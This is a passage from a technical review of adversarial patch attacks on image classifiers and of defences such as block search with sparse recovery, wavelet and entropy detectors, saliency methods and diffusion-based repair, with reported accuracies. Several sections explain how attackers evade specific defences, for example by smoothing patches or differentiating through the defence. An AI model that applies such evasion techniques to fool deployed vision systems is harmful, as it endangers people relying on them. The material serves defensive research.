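These ratios probably overstate how many more pixels a clustered attack needs, because the second version does not limit the number of pixels it changes inside windows it has already touched. A rival clustered attack fooled the transformer with 374 pixels on average, and a rival free attack needed 142 (it failed on 0.1% of images), which lowers the ratio to 2.6. On the other hand, the clusters may lie in several places and take any shape, so an attacker restricted to one square might need more pixels.

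Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, did test single squares. Their attacker sees only the scores that the network returns. The attack makes a random change to the positions or colours of the bad pixels, keeps it if the correct label loses ground to its closest rival, and repeats this up to 10,000 times. These are the success rates on 224 × 224 ImageNet photographs when any wrong label will do:

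| Pixels the attacker may change | Number | VGG | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, anywhere | 50 | 97.6% | 94.6% |
| Any, anywhere | 150 | 100% | 100% |
| One 20 × 20 square, anywhere | 400 | 87.8% | 79.5% |
| A frame 2 pixels wide around the edge | 1,776 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

Fifty freely placed pixels did better than a 400-pixel square. The frame is connected, but its position is fixed and it leaves the middle of the picture uncovered, which may be why it needs so many pixels. (The paper gives 1,176 pixels for the frame, but 224² − 220² is 1,776.)

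Part of the gap reflects the difficulty of the search. With full access to the network, an existing patch attack raised the success rate of the 20 × 20 square to 98.3% on VGG, but only to 82.2% on ResNet-50. The gap is wider when the attacker wants a particular label. With 150 pixels placed anywhere in the image, Croce and colleagues produced a randomly chosen label on 98.2% of images for VGG and 95.6% for ResNet-50. With a 40 × 40 square (1,600 pixels), the rates were 72.7% and 55.6%, although the attack used half as many queries. A square of that size roughly matched the scattered pixels only when the attacker had full access, at 99.4% and 94.8%.

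One recent result seems to point the other way. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) attacked networks with free pixels and with patches at nearly equal budgets. They combined searches that use the network's derivatives with the random search of Croce and colleagues. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, 200 free pixels reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 83.0% to zero, and two 10 × 10 patches reduced it to 4.0%. A second network, which they trained on images with free-pixel attacks, kept 61.2% accuracy against 200 free pixels but 10.0% against the two patches.

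Two 10 × 10 patches are also a choice of 200 free pixels, so the patches cannot be the stronger attack. The second network's true accuracy against free pixels can therefore be no higher than about 10%, and the free-pixel search failed to find attacks that exist. A free-pixel attacker has far more sets of pixels to choose from, which is an advantage in theory but also makes the search harder. The same thing happened on CIFAR-10, where a network trained against free pixels kept 61.7% accuracy against 20 free pixels but 46.7% against two 3 × 3 patches, which change only 18 pixels.

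Accuracy measured against scattered pixels may greatly overstate accuracy against a sticker, and a defender who has trained only against scattered changes should not expect protection from one. Training against patches helps. When Zhong and Liu trained a network on images with 10 × 10 patches, its accuracy against two such patches was 35.8% instead of 10.0%, and its accuracy on clean images was 81.6%, close to the ordinary network's 83.0%.

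## Finding the corrupted block by testing every position

Bafna and colleagues tried to remove the patch from the image, whereas training a network on patched images leaves it there. They considered full recovery impossible for the toaster patch, so their method, Patchwise IHT, uses the fact that a block has only a small number of possible positions. It assumes that all the corruption lies in one square block of ℓ × ℓ pixels, runs iterative hard thresholding once for each position, and selects the block whose removal leaves the image sparsest in frequency.

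### One candidate block at a time

Call the candidate block B, and write P_B for the operation that keeps the pixels inside B and sets the others to zero. Each pass computes

new x̂ = H_k(F(y − old e)),

new e = P_B(y − F⁻¹(old x̂)).

The first line is the same as in ordinary IHT. The second is simpler than before because the algorithm no longer has to identify the bad pixels. It treats every pixel inside B as bad and every pixel outside as good, so the corruption e is the difference between the observed picture and the estimated one inside B, and zero outside. In the corrected picture y − e, the pixels outside B match the photograph exactly, and those inside B continue the surroundings with k waves.

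Take a row of eight pixels of brightness 5 again, and let the attacker overwrite two neighbours:

y = (5, 5, 5, 13, 1, 5, 5, 5).

With k = 1 and a block two pixels long, there are seven positions to test. Suppose the algorithm is testing pixels 4 and 5, and its current estimate is a flat picture at the row's average brightness, 5.5. It sets the corruption of those pixels to 7.5 and −4.5. Subtracting the corruption leaves both pixels at 5.5, so the next average is 5.125, and further passes bring it to 5. For any block, the estimate settles at the average of the six pixels outside it. The energy left after subtracting this flat picture from the corrected row measures how far that row is from being 1-sparse.

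| Block tested | Estimated brightness | Unexplained energy |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels 4 and 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Pixels 3 and 4 | 4.33 | 13.3 |
| Pixels 5 and 6 | 6.33 | 53.3 |
| Any of the other four | 5.67 | 77.3 |

The search picks the right block. It would still do so if the clean row had some detail, as long as that detail was weaker than the attacker's.

For the same reason, the method needs only mild sparsity. Ordinary IHT gives the classifier an image built entirely from the k coefficients, so they have to represent the whole image. The block search uses them only to fill the hole and score each candidate block. Most of the fine detail in a photograph worsens every candidate's score by about the same amount, so the comparison depends mainly on the pixels that one block removes and another leaves in. Because the classifier receives most of the original photograph, an ordinary pretrained network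 will do.

### The printed algorithm does something else

The paper's pseudocode differs from this description in two places. It keeps the t largest entries of the corruption instead of projecting onto the block. If those entries can come from anywhere in the image, the step gives the same result for every candidate block, so the search cannot identify the corrupted one.

The pseudocode also compares norms where the text compares sparsity. This would be harmless if the norm measured only the part of the picture that the k waves leave unexplained, as in the last column of the table. The norm of the whole corrected picture would not work as a score. In the eight-pixel row, it is 14.1 for the right block, 12.8 for pixels 3 and 4, and 19.3 for pixels 5 and 6, so choosing either the smallest or the largest would remove the wrong pair. The version in the text makes more sense, but anyone repeating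 the experiment would need to determine which version produced the results.

### The toaster patch on 700 photographs

Bafna and colleagues tested the search on 700 ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, with a pretrained ResNet-50 and a toaster patch about 80 pixels across.

| | Clean | Patched | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label ranked first | 76.4% | 12.0% | 59.7% |
| Right label among the first five | 92.3% | 63.9% | 80.4% |
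| "Toaster" ranked first | not given | 85.7% | 4.7% |

The correction recovered about three quarters of the lost top-1 accuracy. With 700 images, the sampling error on the 59.7% figure is about ±3.6 percentage points, far too small to explain the gain.

Top-1 accuracy still ended 16.7 points below the clean figure. Images still labeled "toaster" account for at most 4.7 of those points, so the other 12 or so must have other causes. An 80 × 80 block hides 12.8% of the picture, sometimes including the object itself, and the smooth fill may cause errors in a network that was never trained on such fills. The search may also have removed the wrong block, but one that covered enough of the patch to stop the "toaster" label. Removing the same blocks from clean photographs would have separated the errors caused by lost information from those caused by the search.

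### The cost of 21,025 runs

Assuming IHT makes 20 passes for each of the 21,025 positions of an 80 × 80 block, the search needs 420,500 passes. Each pass transforms three colour channels into frequencies and back, so the total is about 2.5 million transforms. That takes between five and ten trillion arithmetic operations, several hundred to a thousand times as many as ResNet-50 needs to classify the picture. A modern graphics processor could probably finish in seconds, which may be acceptable for checking a single upload but is much too slow for a car's camera.

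Twenty passes may also be too few to fill the hole well. In the earlier example of a 75 × 75 square, the glow's part of the error needed about 400 passes to shrink tenfold, so after 20 passes the fill would still depend heavily on the starting guess. A defender could use a few passes to choose the block and many more to fill it.

The defender doesn't need to test every position. Every possible 80-pixel block fits inside at least one of 324 slightly larger blocks, 88 pixels wide and spaced 8 pixels apart, but each of these hides 15.4% of the picture instead of 12.8%.

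### Unknown sizes, busy scenes and smooth patches

The search assumes that ℓ is known. If the defender sets it to 60 and the damage is an 80 × 80 square, every position leaves at least 2,800 bad pixels. Trying all sizes from 20 to 100 pixels raises the number of candidates to about 2.25 million, and scores for different sizes are not comparable. A larger block can use any fill available to a smaller block inside it, so its best score is always at least as good. In the eight-pixel row, removing pixels 3, 4 and 5 also leaves no unexplained energy. Without a penalty for size, the search would tend to remove the largest block allowed.

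A busy region in the real scene causes a different error. The search removes whatever is hardest to describe with a few waves, which can be foliage, a fence or a page of text. If a bush contributes 400 units of unexplained energy and the patch 300, the search removes the bush and leaves the patch. The method as described always returns the best candidate, so it removes a block even from a clean photograph. If the photograph shows a zebra standing on sand, it removes the zebra. Bafna and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate for clean images. A defender needs one because nearly all the pictures a real system receives are clean.

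The attacker can also make the patch smooth, so that a few large waves describe it and removing it makes the picture hardly any sparser. The soft glow in the 75 × 75 square was an extreme case. Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, argue that smoothness reduces the patch's effective dimension and therefore the attack's success rate. For example, restricting an 80 × 80 colour patch to the 10 × 10 lowest-frequency waves in each colour cuts the number of adjustable values from 19,200 to 300.

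How much this hurts depends on the target, and some attackers want smooth patches for other reasons. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022) describes an attack that learns how much weight to give each frequency in the patch. Shrinking an image removes more of its high frequencies than its low ones, so a patch that relies on low frequencies works better on people who appear small in the image.

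### The missing adaptive test

No theorem guarantees that the search finds the corrupted block. The patch is too large for the recovery theorem, and Bafna and colleagues do not prove that the right block gives the sparsest picture. The evidence for the search is the experiment with the toaster patch, which its makers designed to fool ordinary classifiers without knowing about any such search.

Nobody seems to have published an attack on Patchwise IHT, or a re-test that it survived. When Tramèr and colleagues broke the few-pixel defence, they attacked only the correction of scattered pixels, not the patch search. Dhaliwal and Hambrook extended the recovery theory, but their experiments on pixel corruption used scattered pixels.

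*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) found that simple attacks with full knowledge of the system easily broke most existing defences that, like the block search, process the image before classifying it. An attack on the block search would not have to be complicated either. The choice of block jumps from one position to another, so it has no useful derivative, but the attacker can leave it out of the calculation. The attacker would only need to penalise the patch for energy outside its largest frequency coefficients, and keep adjusting it until some piece of scenery scores worse than the patch. Researchers have tried attacks of this kind on later detectors that also rely on frequencies.

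### Detectors that measure frequencies locally

*Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) describes a test that needs much less computation. It slides a small window over the image, applies the cosine transform inside each window, and adds up the sizes of the coefficients for frequencies that are high both horizontally and vertically. It then looks for a large, roughly rectangular area where this sum is high, and blacks it out. The outlines of real objects also produce high frequencies, so the method uses a depth map (the distance to each pixel) to ignore windows where the depth jumps. A flat poster full of text would still look suspicious, because its edges involve no change of depth. The method assumes that patches have strong high frequencies throughout. Its stated purpose is to limit how many edges, and so how many distinct features,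 an attacker can fit into the patch.

Arvinte and colleagues used wavelets instead of a sliding window. They removed noise from each image in the wavelet domain, subtracted the result from the original, and trained a small network to recognise patches in the difference. The system also flags an image if the classifier's confidence in its label is too low. It does not repair the images it flags. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with patches covering up to 6.25% of the image.

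The detector caught 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.00% when the patch was unrestricted and its maker did not know about the detector. Catching the same share of patches that changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range raised the false-alarm rate to 25.75%. The detector did worst on these faint patches, but they were also the least effective attack, fooling the classifier in only 15.89% of attempts.

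The detector did less well against attackers who knew about it. The denoising step has no usable derivative, so Arvinte and colleagues computed the step exactly when evaluating the patch and treated its derivative as 1 when improving the patch. With a 6 × 6 patch at a random position, this attack got past both the classifier and the detector in 32.05% of attempts. For 87.8% of the images, it succeeded at one or more of the 40 positions they tried. An attacker can therefore also search the short list of positions for one that works. Even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, only 8% of images resisted the attack at every position under the default setting. A stricter setting protected half of the images but raised the false-alarm rate to 17%.

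Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough recent test in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. Their defence computes Haar wavelet coefficients at three scales, averages each over its neighbours, and blurs every region where the result exceeds a threshold. They used it to protect programs that find people in photographs, and scored each program by average precision, which is 100 if it finds every person without false detections. They combined the wavelet step with adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, here ones with small changes to every pixel.

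| Patch against the person detector | Wavelet step alone | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Made without knowledge of the defence | 83.75 | 93.21 |
| Optimised through the whole defence | 71.68 | 90.04 |
| Also penalised for large wavelet coefficients | 71.85 | 88.00 |
| Limited to a narrow range of brightness | 58.78 | 92.71 |

With no defence, the score was 96.21 on clean images and 36.99 under attack. The last row shows a weakness of frequency detectors used alone. The successful patches had smaller wavelet coefficients than ordinary scenery, so a stricter threshold would have flagged the scenery first. Adversarial training handled these low-contrast patches much better, but on its own it scored only 55.46 against a patch designed to defeat it. Each half of the defence therefore compensated for a weakness in the other.

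Zhang and colleagues argue that this division of labour is complete, because a patch with small wavelet coefficients must also change the pixels only slightly. They prove only the converse, that small pixel changes produce small coefficients, and a smooth patch is a counterexample to their claim. If the brightness rises by 3 grey levels per pixel across an 80-pixel patch, from 0 to 237, the coefficients inside it are 3, 12 and 48 grey levels at the three scales, below the thresholds of about 43, 87 and 173. Such a patch would pass the wavelet step despite using almost the whole brightness range. The penalised attack in the table could in principle have found patches of this type, and adversarial training held it to 88.00. The gap may therefore matter less in practice than in the proof, although Zhang and colleagues tried only one penalty strength.

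When Zhang and colleagues replaced the wavelets with a Fourier or cosine transform, the score fell from 88.00 to 55.50 and 55.39, no better than adversarial training alone. They attribute this to the fact that these waves cover the whole picture and carry no information about position. Patchwise IHT uses the same waves, so it needs its slow search, testing one block after another, to find the position. The result therefore does not show that the search fails. By comparison, the single-scale version of the wavelet step added less than a millisecond to a running time of 22.5 milliseconds, and the full version brought the total to 56.8.

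Zhang and colleagues also ran a test closer to the toaster experiment, using ResNet-50 and patches covering 10% of ImageNet photographs. Across five target labels, the attack failed on 78.74% to 99.96% of images, compared with 16.30% to 75.80% under adversarial training alone. In the toaster experiment, it failed on 95.3% after correction. An attack counts as failed in these figures whenever the network does not give the attacker's label, even if its answer is still wrong.

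### Low-rank methods

A picture can be simple without being sparse in any fixed set of waves. The singular value decomposition (SVD) treats one colour channel as a matrix and writes it as a sum of layers. Each layer is a column pattern multiplied by a row pattern, and the number of layers needed is the rank. A wave of the two-dimensional cosine transform is a vertical wave multiplied by a horizontal one, so it has rank 1, and a picture made of k waves has rank at most k. Because the SVD's patterns are fitted to the picture, fewer than k layers are often enough.

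*DefensiveDR* (2023) defends against patches by keeping only the strongest layers of the picture and discarding the rest, much as JPEG does with waves. The same researchers, Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues, then added a search for the patch in *ODDR* (2023). *ODDR* cuts the picture into overlapping squares of 20 × 20 pixels and looks for squares unlike the others with an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits a collection at random values of random features. An unusual item ends up alone after fewer splits than a typical one. Where enough unusual squares overlap, the method centres a mask on the most unusual one and replaces the masked area with a low-rank version. It uses low rank only for this repair, not to find the patch.

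Reducing the rank recovered more accuracy when the method located the patch first. On ImageNet photographs, the patch attack of Brown and colleagues lowered ResNet-152's accuracy from 81.2% to 39.3%. Rank reduction brought it back to 66.2% without a search for the patch and to 79.1% with one. With a different patch attack on a Swin transformer, rank reduction without the search lowered accuracy further, from 69.8% to 58.9%, while rank reduction with the search raised it to 81.8%. The method took 0.034 seconds per image on an ordinary processor.

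For ResNet-50, ODDR reached 75.6% accuracy and Patchwise IHT reached 59.7%, but ODDR was tested against a weaker patch. Before any repair, the network classified 38.8% of the patched images correctly in the ODDR test, compared with 12.0% in the toaster experiment. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tuned the mask size for the reported results between 5 and 50 pixels, so even their largest mask would not cover an 80-pixel patch.

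Their test against an informed attacker is weak evidence for the defence, because the attack did little damage even to an undefended network. They forced the average and spread of the patch's pixel values to stay close to those of ordinary squares from the image. The resulting patch apparently lowered the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50 only from 78% to 73%, and the defence raised it to 76%. A smooth patch would also be hard for the repair step to remove. For example, a soft glow made by multiplying a horizontal bump by a vertical one has rank 1, so a low-rank version of the block could keep it entirely.

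## Other ways to locate a corrupted region and repair it

Besides frequency content, defenders have used other signals to find a patch, some from the pixels and some from the classifier's response to them. An attacker who knows the detector will try to weaken the signal it uses, so the best signals are those the attacker cannot remove without making the patch ineffective.

### Strong local gradients

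Brightness usually changes abruptly inside a patch. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, measure how fast it changes horizontally and vertically at each pixel, combine the two into one gradient, and rescale the result so that the smallest value in the image is 0 and the largest is 1. Call this value g. They then cut the image into overlapping windows of 15 × 15 pixels and set g to zero in every window where its average is 0.1 or less. Finally, they darken the pixels that remain marked:

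new pixel = old pixel × (1 − λg),

with λ = 2.3 and λg capped at 1. Any pixel in a marked window with g above 0.43 turns black.

The windows protect the outlines of real objects. A sharp edge one pixel wide that crosses a window gives an average of at most 15/225 = 0.067, so the method leaves it unchanged. Two such edges in the same window give 0.13, and the method darkens both.

In the earlier row (5, 5, 5, 13, 1, 5, 5, 5), the differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 8, 12, 4, 0 and 0. If the whole row is one window and each difference is assigned to the pixel on its left, the result is (5, 5, 0, 0, 0.2, 5, 5, 5). This darkens the two corrupted pixels and one good neighbour. The method removes the attacker's pattern but does not restore the original values.

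On ImageNet, a 42 × 42 patch near the border reduced the accuracy of Inception v3, a convolutional network, from 75.6% to 11.0%. Smoothing raised it to 70.9%, close to the 71.1% measured on clean images with smoothing. The attacker who made these patches did not know about the defence. Naseer and colleagues also tried an informed attack, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which treats the derivative of the defence as 1. It produced the attacker's chosen label on 18% of images, compared with 88% for the undefended network. Arvinte and colleagues later used the same approximation on their denoising step.

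Chiang and colleagues broke the defence by differentiating the smoothing formula. The window test has no useful derivative, but the derivative of the multiplication was enough for the attack. They also used BPDA to break digital watermarking, a defence by Hayes described in the next subsection. The table gives the accuracy that remained after the attacks.

| Patch | Smoothing, attacker unaware | Smoothing, attacker aware | Watermarking, attacker unaware | Watermarking, attacker aware |
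|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 × 52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

These attackers could place patches only in the corners, so a free choice of position would probably have lowered the figures further.

BPDA probably failed against smoothing because it assumes that a change to a pixel reaches the classifier. Smoothing breaks this assumption by turning the roughest pixels black whatever their colour. With the true derivative, an attacker can see that making neighbouring pixels more alike lets them through. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring, since Chiang and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) again used BPDA, with patches covering 5% of the image, and found that smoothing kept 77.4% accuracy while watermarking kept 5.0%. A defence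 can therefore do well against BPDA and still fail against a more direct attack. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) nevertheless describes smoothing as the most resistant to BPDA among defences against localised attacks.

An attacker can avoid this detector by reducing the contrast between neighbouring pixels. This sacrifices little, because only some patches have abrupt changes from pixel to pixel and an attack can work without them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which compares defences for programs that find objects in pictures, reports that attackers can bypass smoothing fairly easily by adding a penalty for roughness.

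### Concentrated influence on the output

Hayes locates a patch with a saliency map, which shows how much each pixel raises the score of the predicted label. In an ordinary photograph the influential pixels are fairly sparse, but a patch produces a dense cluster of them. The defence selects pixels whose saliency exceeds a threshold, closes small gaps between them, discards connected regions below a minimum area, and blacks out the remaining regions. Hayes called the method digital watermarking because removing a patch resembles removing a watermark.

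The method restored the right answer in 98.0% of cases against patches that covered 2% of the image and forced a chosen label with 90% confidence, but in only 63.0% against attacks that stopped as soon as the label changed. A patch just strong enough to change the label has less influence and is harder to find, so one way for an attacker to avoid detection is to accept lower confidence in the wrong label.

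An attacker can also weaken the defence by giving up contiguity. Hayes kept the number of changed pixels at 2% and let the attacker spread them out. The defence's success rate fell to 91.2% when the pixels lay within 5% of the image, to 29.9% within a quarter of it, and to 4.6% when they could lie anywhere. An attacker can scatter pixels this way in an uploaded file but not with a single sticker. Chiang and colleagues later showed, with an attack that used solid squares, that limiting the attacker to a sticker does not give much protection either.

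*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) adds a test of the influential region on other images. It locates the region with Grad-CAM, which uses the network's last layers to produce a coarse heat map for a label. To separate the patch from real objects, it subtracts the heat maps for other labels that the network gives to parts of the picture. It then pastes the suspicious region onto 100 clean photographs and counts how many change to the suspicious label.

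A large picture of a real dog might also change many labels by covering what was there. Chou and colleagues therefore paste random noise of the same shape onto the same photographs and record the network's average confidence. If the region changes 90 labels out of 100 but the network stays confident when noise replaces it, the region's content must be responsible. If the noise lowers confidence, the region may just be hiding what is underneath. They fit a curve to the results for clean images and flag any image whose result lies too far beyond it.

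SentiNet caught 98.5% of the successful toaster patches, which covered about a quarter of each image, and raised false alarms on 4.8% of clean images. In video of a printed patch beside a banana, it caught 93.7% of the frames and wrongly flagged 9.8% of clean ones. It took about 2.5 seconds per image, mostly spent dividing the picture into candidate regions.

Chou and colleagues tested attackers who tried to fool the classifier and shrink the heat map at the same time. At the best balance between the two goals, about 10% of attempts achieved both. Attempts to move the heat map elsewhere failed because a patch could change the map only near itself. The test with pasted regions assumes that the patch works on any scene, but an attacker who needs to fool the classifier only once can design a patch for one photograph. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that such patches may be a problem and leave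 them to future work.

*Jujutsu* (2021), which also starts from a saliency map, reports catching over 97% of attacks, with false alarms on 0.67% of clean images. Both methods work best against patches that strongly affect many images. *IAP* (2025) describes an attack that makes patches hard to see by fitting their position and content to each image. These patches got past Jujutsu, Hayes's method and four other defences at high rates.

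### Entropy and total variation

The entropy of a window measures how varied its pixel values are. If a fraction pᵢ of the pixels has value i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

It is zero when all pixels are equal and 3 bits when eight pixels all differ. Total variation adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels instead. The two measures can disagree:

| Row of eight pixels | Total variation | Entropy |
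|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 5, 5, 5, 13, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 24 | 1.06 bits |
| 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 13 | 12 | 1.06 bits |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 3 bits |

Rearranging the pixels in a window changes its total variation but not its entropy. An attacker who smooths a patch therefore lowers its total variation but not necessarily its entropy. To lower the entropy, the attacker has to use fewer different pixel values, which restricts the pattern that fools the classifier.

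*Jedi* (Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) locates patches by their high entropy. According to *SpaNN* (2025), a paper on another detector, Jedi computes an entropy map of the image and keeps the parts above a threshold, which depends on this map and on the entropy of clean images. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, then turns the result into a cleaner mask. Jedi fills the masked area from its surroundings and classifies the image again. In the version *SpaNN* describes, a changed label counts as a detected attack, so removing a harmless region raises an alarm only if it changes the label.

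Tarchoun and colleagues report that Jedi found 90% of patches on average and corrected up to 94% of successful attacks, compared with 75% for gradient smoothing and 65% for Jujutsu. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that attackers gained little by penalising entropy, because doing so also weakened their patches.

Sharma, Munz and Narayan (2023), in *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal*, use total variation. They cut a 224 × 224 image into 64 blocks of 28 × 28 pixels and compute the total variation of each block in each colour channel. A block is suspicious if its score exceeds

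Q₃ + 1.5 (Q₃ − Q₁),

where a quarter of the blocks score below Q₁ and a quarter above Q₃. If Q₁ is 300 and Q₃ is 500, for example, the limit is 800. The method sets suspicious blocks to zero and fills them with a small generative network.

Across six older networks, with patches covering 5% to 6% of the image, average accuracy rose from 42.4% to 60.1% on patched images and fell from 69.9% to 66.7% on clean ones. Much smaller blocks caused many more false alarms, and much larger ones diluted the patch so much that it no longer stood out.

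The rule also restricts how large a patch the method can find. If a patch fills more than a quarter of the blocks, Q₃ is the score of a patch block, and the limit rises above most of the patch. An 80 × 80 patch touches 9 to 16 of the 64 blocks, so it can come close to this size. Busy scenery also raises the limit, so a rougher patch can escape detection. Sharma and colleagues found little difference between patches made for the network under attack and patches made for other networks, but neither kind was designed to keep its total variation low.

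### Networks trained to find patches

A defender can also train a network on patched images to recognize patches. Segment and Complete, which Liu and colleagues published in 2022, trains a segmentation network to label the pixels that belong to a patch. The method then extends the labeled area to a full patch shape and removes it. PatchZero, from 2023, also detects patch pixels and sets them to zero.

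An attacker can most easily evade the segmentation network with a patch unlike those in its training set. Against Segment and Complete, the patches in *IAP* succeeded in up to 100% of attempts, while the best of the other patch attacks in the comparison succeeded in 11.6%. *IAP* made its patches to fool the classifier and did not try to fool the segmentation network.

Kumar and Agarwal tested simpler detectors, which only decide whether an image contains a patch. A standard classifier using features from VGG-16, an older convolutional network, was right on at least 99% of COCO photographs when it had trained on the same patch. Features from a vision transformer worked better on patches the classifier had not trained on, so a defender who chose between the two by their accuracy on familiar patches would choose the wrong one for a new attack.

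### Regions that a generative model redraws differently

Recent defences use diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. *DiffPAD*, by Fu, Zhang and colleagues, shrinks the suspicious image and uses such a model to enlarge it again. The model was trained on ordinary pictures, so it redraws ordinary scenery fairly accurately but a patch much less accurately.

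DiffPAD counts the pixels that changed by more than a threshold and uses this count as the patch's area. The threshold is a constant plus a multiple of the average squared change over the whole image. Fu and colleagues justify this with a theorem that gives an upper bound on the change, which grows linearly with the patch's area, and with experiments that show a roughly linear relation. DiffPAD then slides a square of the estimated size over the image and chooses the position that contains the most changed pixels. For patches covering 3% to 7% of the image, the overlap between the estimated and true squares was 80% to 87% of their combined area.

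This method estimates the patch's size from the image, whereas Patchwise IHT tests one block of known size at every position. This method still assumes the patch is square, so Fu and colleagues expect trouble with shapes such as spectacle frames. To avoid detection, an attacker needs a patch that the diffusion model redraws accurately, which should rule out much of the fine, unnatural detail that patches normally contain.

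### Scores under adaptive attack

Fu and colleagues compared the newer defences under BPDA on images that Inception v3 had classified correctly. They copied the other methods' scores from the paper on DIFFender, an earlier diffusion defence that uses text prompts to find the patch.

| Defence | Patch attack of Karmon and colleagues | Patch attack of Brown and colleagues | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
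| DiffPAD | 88.3% | 90.0% | 94.1% |
| DIFFender | 71.9% | 88.3% | 91.4% |
| Segment and Complete | 65.2% | 84.2% | 92.8% |
| Jedi | 20.3% | 67.6% | 92.2% |
| None | 8.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The ranking of the methods is more informative than their scores. Gradient smoothing withstood attacks that used BPDA, the same approximation used here, until Chiang and colleagues attacked the defense directly. These attacks also ran for only 100 steps, compared with 500 in the non-adaptive tests. An attack through the diffusion model itself would need much more computation but might be much more effective.

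Jedi's 20.3% is compatible with its good results on object detectors because the attackers had different tasks. On object detectors, they lowered the entropy of the whole patch. With BPDA, they only needed a pattern that still fooled the classifier after Jedi's repair, and that pattern could keep high entropy wherever the mask missed it.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that PAD was the only method based on patch detection or segmentation that was largely unaffected by adaptive attacks. DIFFender held up better than NutNet, which is also based on a generative model, and the paper attributes the difference to the randomness of diffusion. Randomness makes a patch harder to optimise, but an attacker can average over many runs, as with the random starts in the few-pixel defence. The wavelet defence of Zhang and colleagues, which combined a detector with adversarial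 training, remains a stronger example because they tested it with patches optimised through the whole system.

### Filling a hole from the remaining pixels

Suppose now that the defender knows exactly which pixels are bad. Riegler and Bölcskei give a bound for this case. The clean image x is a sum of k known waves, and the defender sees only the good pixels, with some noise. If Δ, the largest fraction of its length that any image made of these waves can have on the bad pixels, is below 1, the defender can recover x with an error of at most

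1/(1 − Δ) × the length of the noise on the good pixels.

The proof also gives a way to do it. As in the block search, P_B keeps only the bad pixels. Write Π for the operation that keeps only the part of a picture made of the k waves. Because x consists of these waves, Πx = x, and the good pixels are

x − P_B x = (I − P_B Π) x.

The repair starts by setting the bad pixels to black. It then finds the part of the picture made of the k waves, copies that part's values at the bad pixels into those pixels, and repeats. The result is g + P_B Πg + (P_B Π)²g + …, where g is the picture with the bad pixels set to black. Each term is at most Δ times as long as the one before, so noise in g grows by a factor of at most 1 + Δ + Δ² + … = 1/(1 − Δ).

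Recovery works surprisingly well when the missing pixels are evenly spaced. Riegler and Bölcskei show that it is stable even with every second pixel in a row missing, provided the image consists of as many consecutive waves as there are missing pixels. For a row of 225 pixels with every third one missing and 75 consecutive waves, the stability constant is 2.4. The general bound, which depends only on the number of missing pixels and the number of waves, would allow at most 14 missing pixels with 14 waves.

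The constant is much larger for a single block. The table again uses the 225 × 225 image in which a ninth of the pixels are corrupted.

| Lowest frequencies in the image | Bound, every third pixel in both directions | Bound, 75 × 75 square | Exact worst case, 75 × 75 square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 × 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 5 × 5 | 1.5 | 26 | 3.6 |
| 7 × 7 | 1.5 | 170 | 9.3 |
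| 9 × 9 | 1.5 | 1,300 | 26 |

The last column shows that the bound is pessimistic. If an image has length 1, the part outside the hole can be as short as √(1 − Δ²), but no shorter. Noise of that length can match this part exactly, so the worst possible magnification is 1/√(1 − Δ²), and the same filling method achieves it.

Even the exact factor is too large for a photograph. The "noise" here includes the detail the k waves leave out. In the earlier example with 49 waves, this detail had a length of 2,700 grey levels, of which about 2,500 would lie on the good pixels. In the worst case, the filled square would be wrong by about 300 grey levels per pixel (root mean square), more than the whole range from black to white. With every third pixel missing, the worst error would be about 12 grey levels. Real detail rarely lines up with the worst case, but using more waves to capture it increases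 the factor. The rule for how the outside share shrinks gives a factor of around a million for just the 30 × 30 lowest frequencies, and the photograph needed about 110 × 110.

Even a defender who has located a patch perfectly cannot calculate the image content it covers. The defender can either blank the region and classify the image without it, or fill the region with plausible content.

### Blanking and plausible fills

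To measure how much the missing content matters, Hayes gave one version of the defence the exact location of the patch. This version fills the hole with a fast method that works inward from the edge, setting each pixel from nearby known pixels and the direction in which their brightness changes. The table shows the share of successful toaster attacks on VGG-19 that each version corrected.

| Share of image covered | Location given | Location found from the saliency map |
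|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| 5% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| 10% | 88.7% | 53.8% |
| 25% | 66.2% | 9.0% |

With the location given, the classifier still got about two thirds of the images right when a quarter of the picture was missing. For patches of 5% or more, finding the region accounted for more of the failures than filling it did. (The two versions also fill the region differently, since the second simply blacks it out.)

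Sharma and colleagues used the same detector to compare blanking the detected region with filling it in. The right label was among the top three guesses for 54% of images without a defence, 70% after blanking, and 79% after filling, averaged over ten patches and an unpatched case. They used a simple network for the filling and expected a better one to outperform it.

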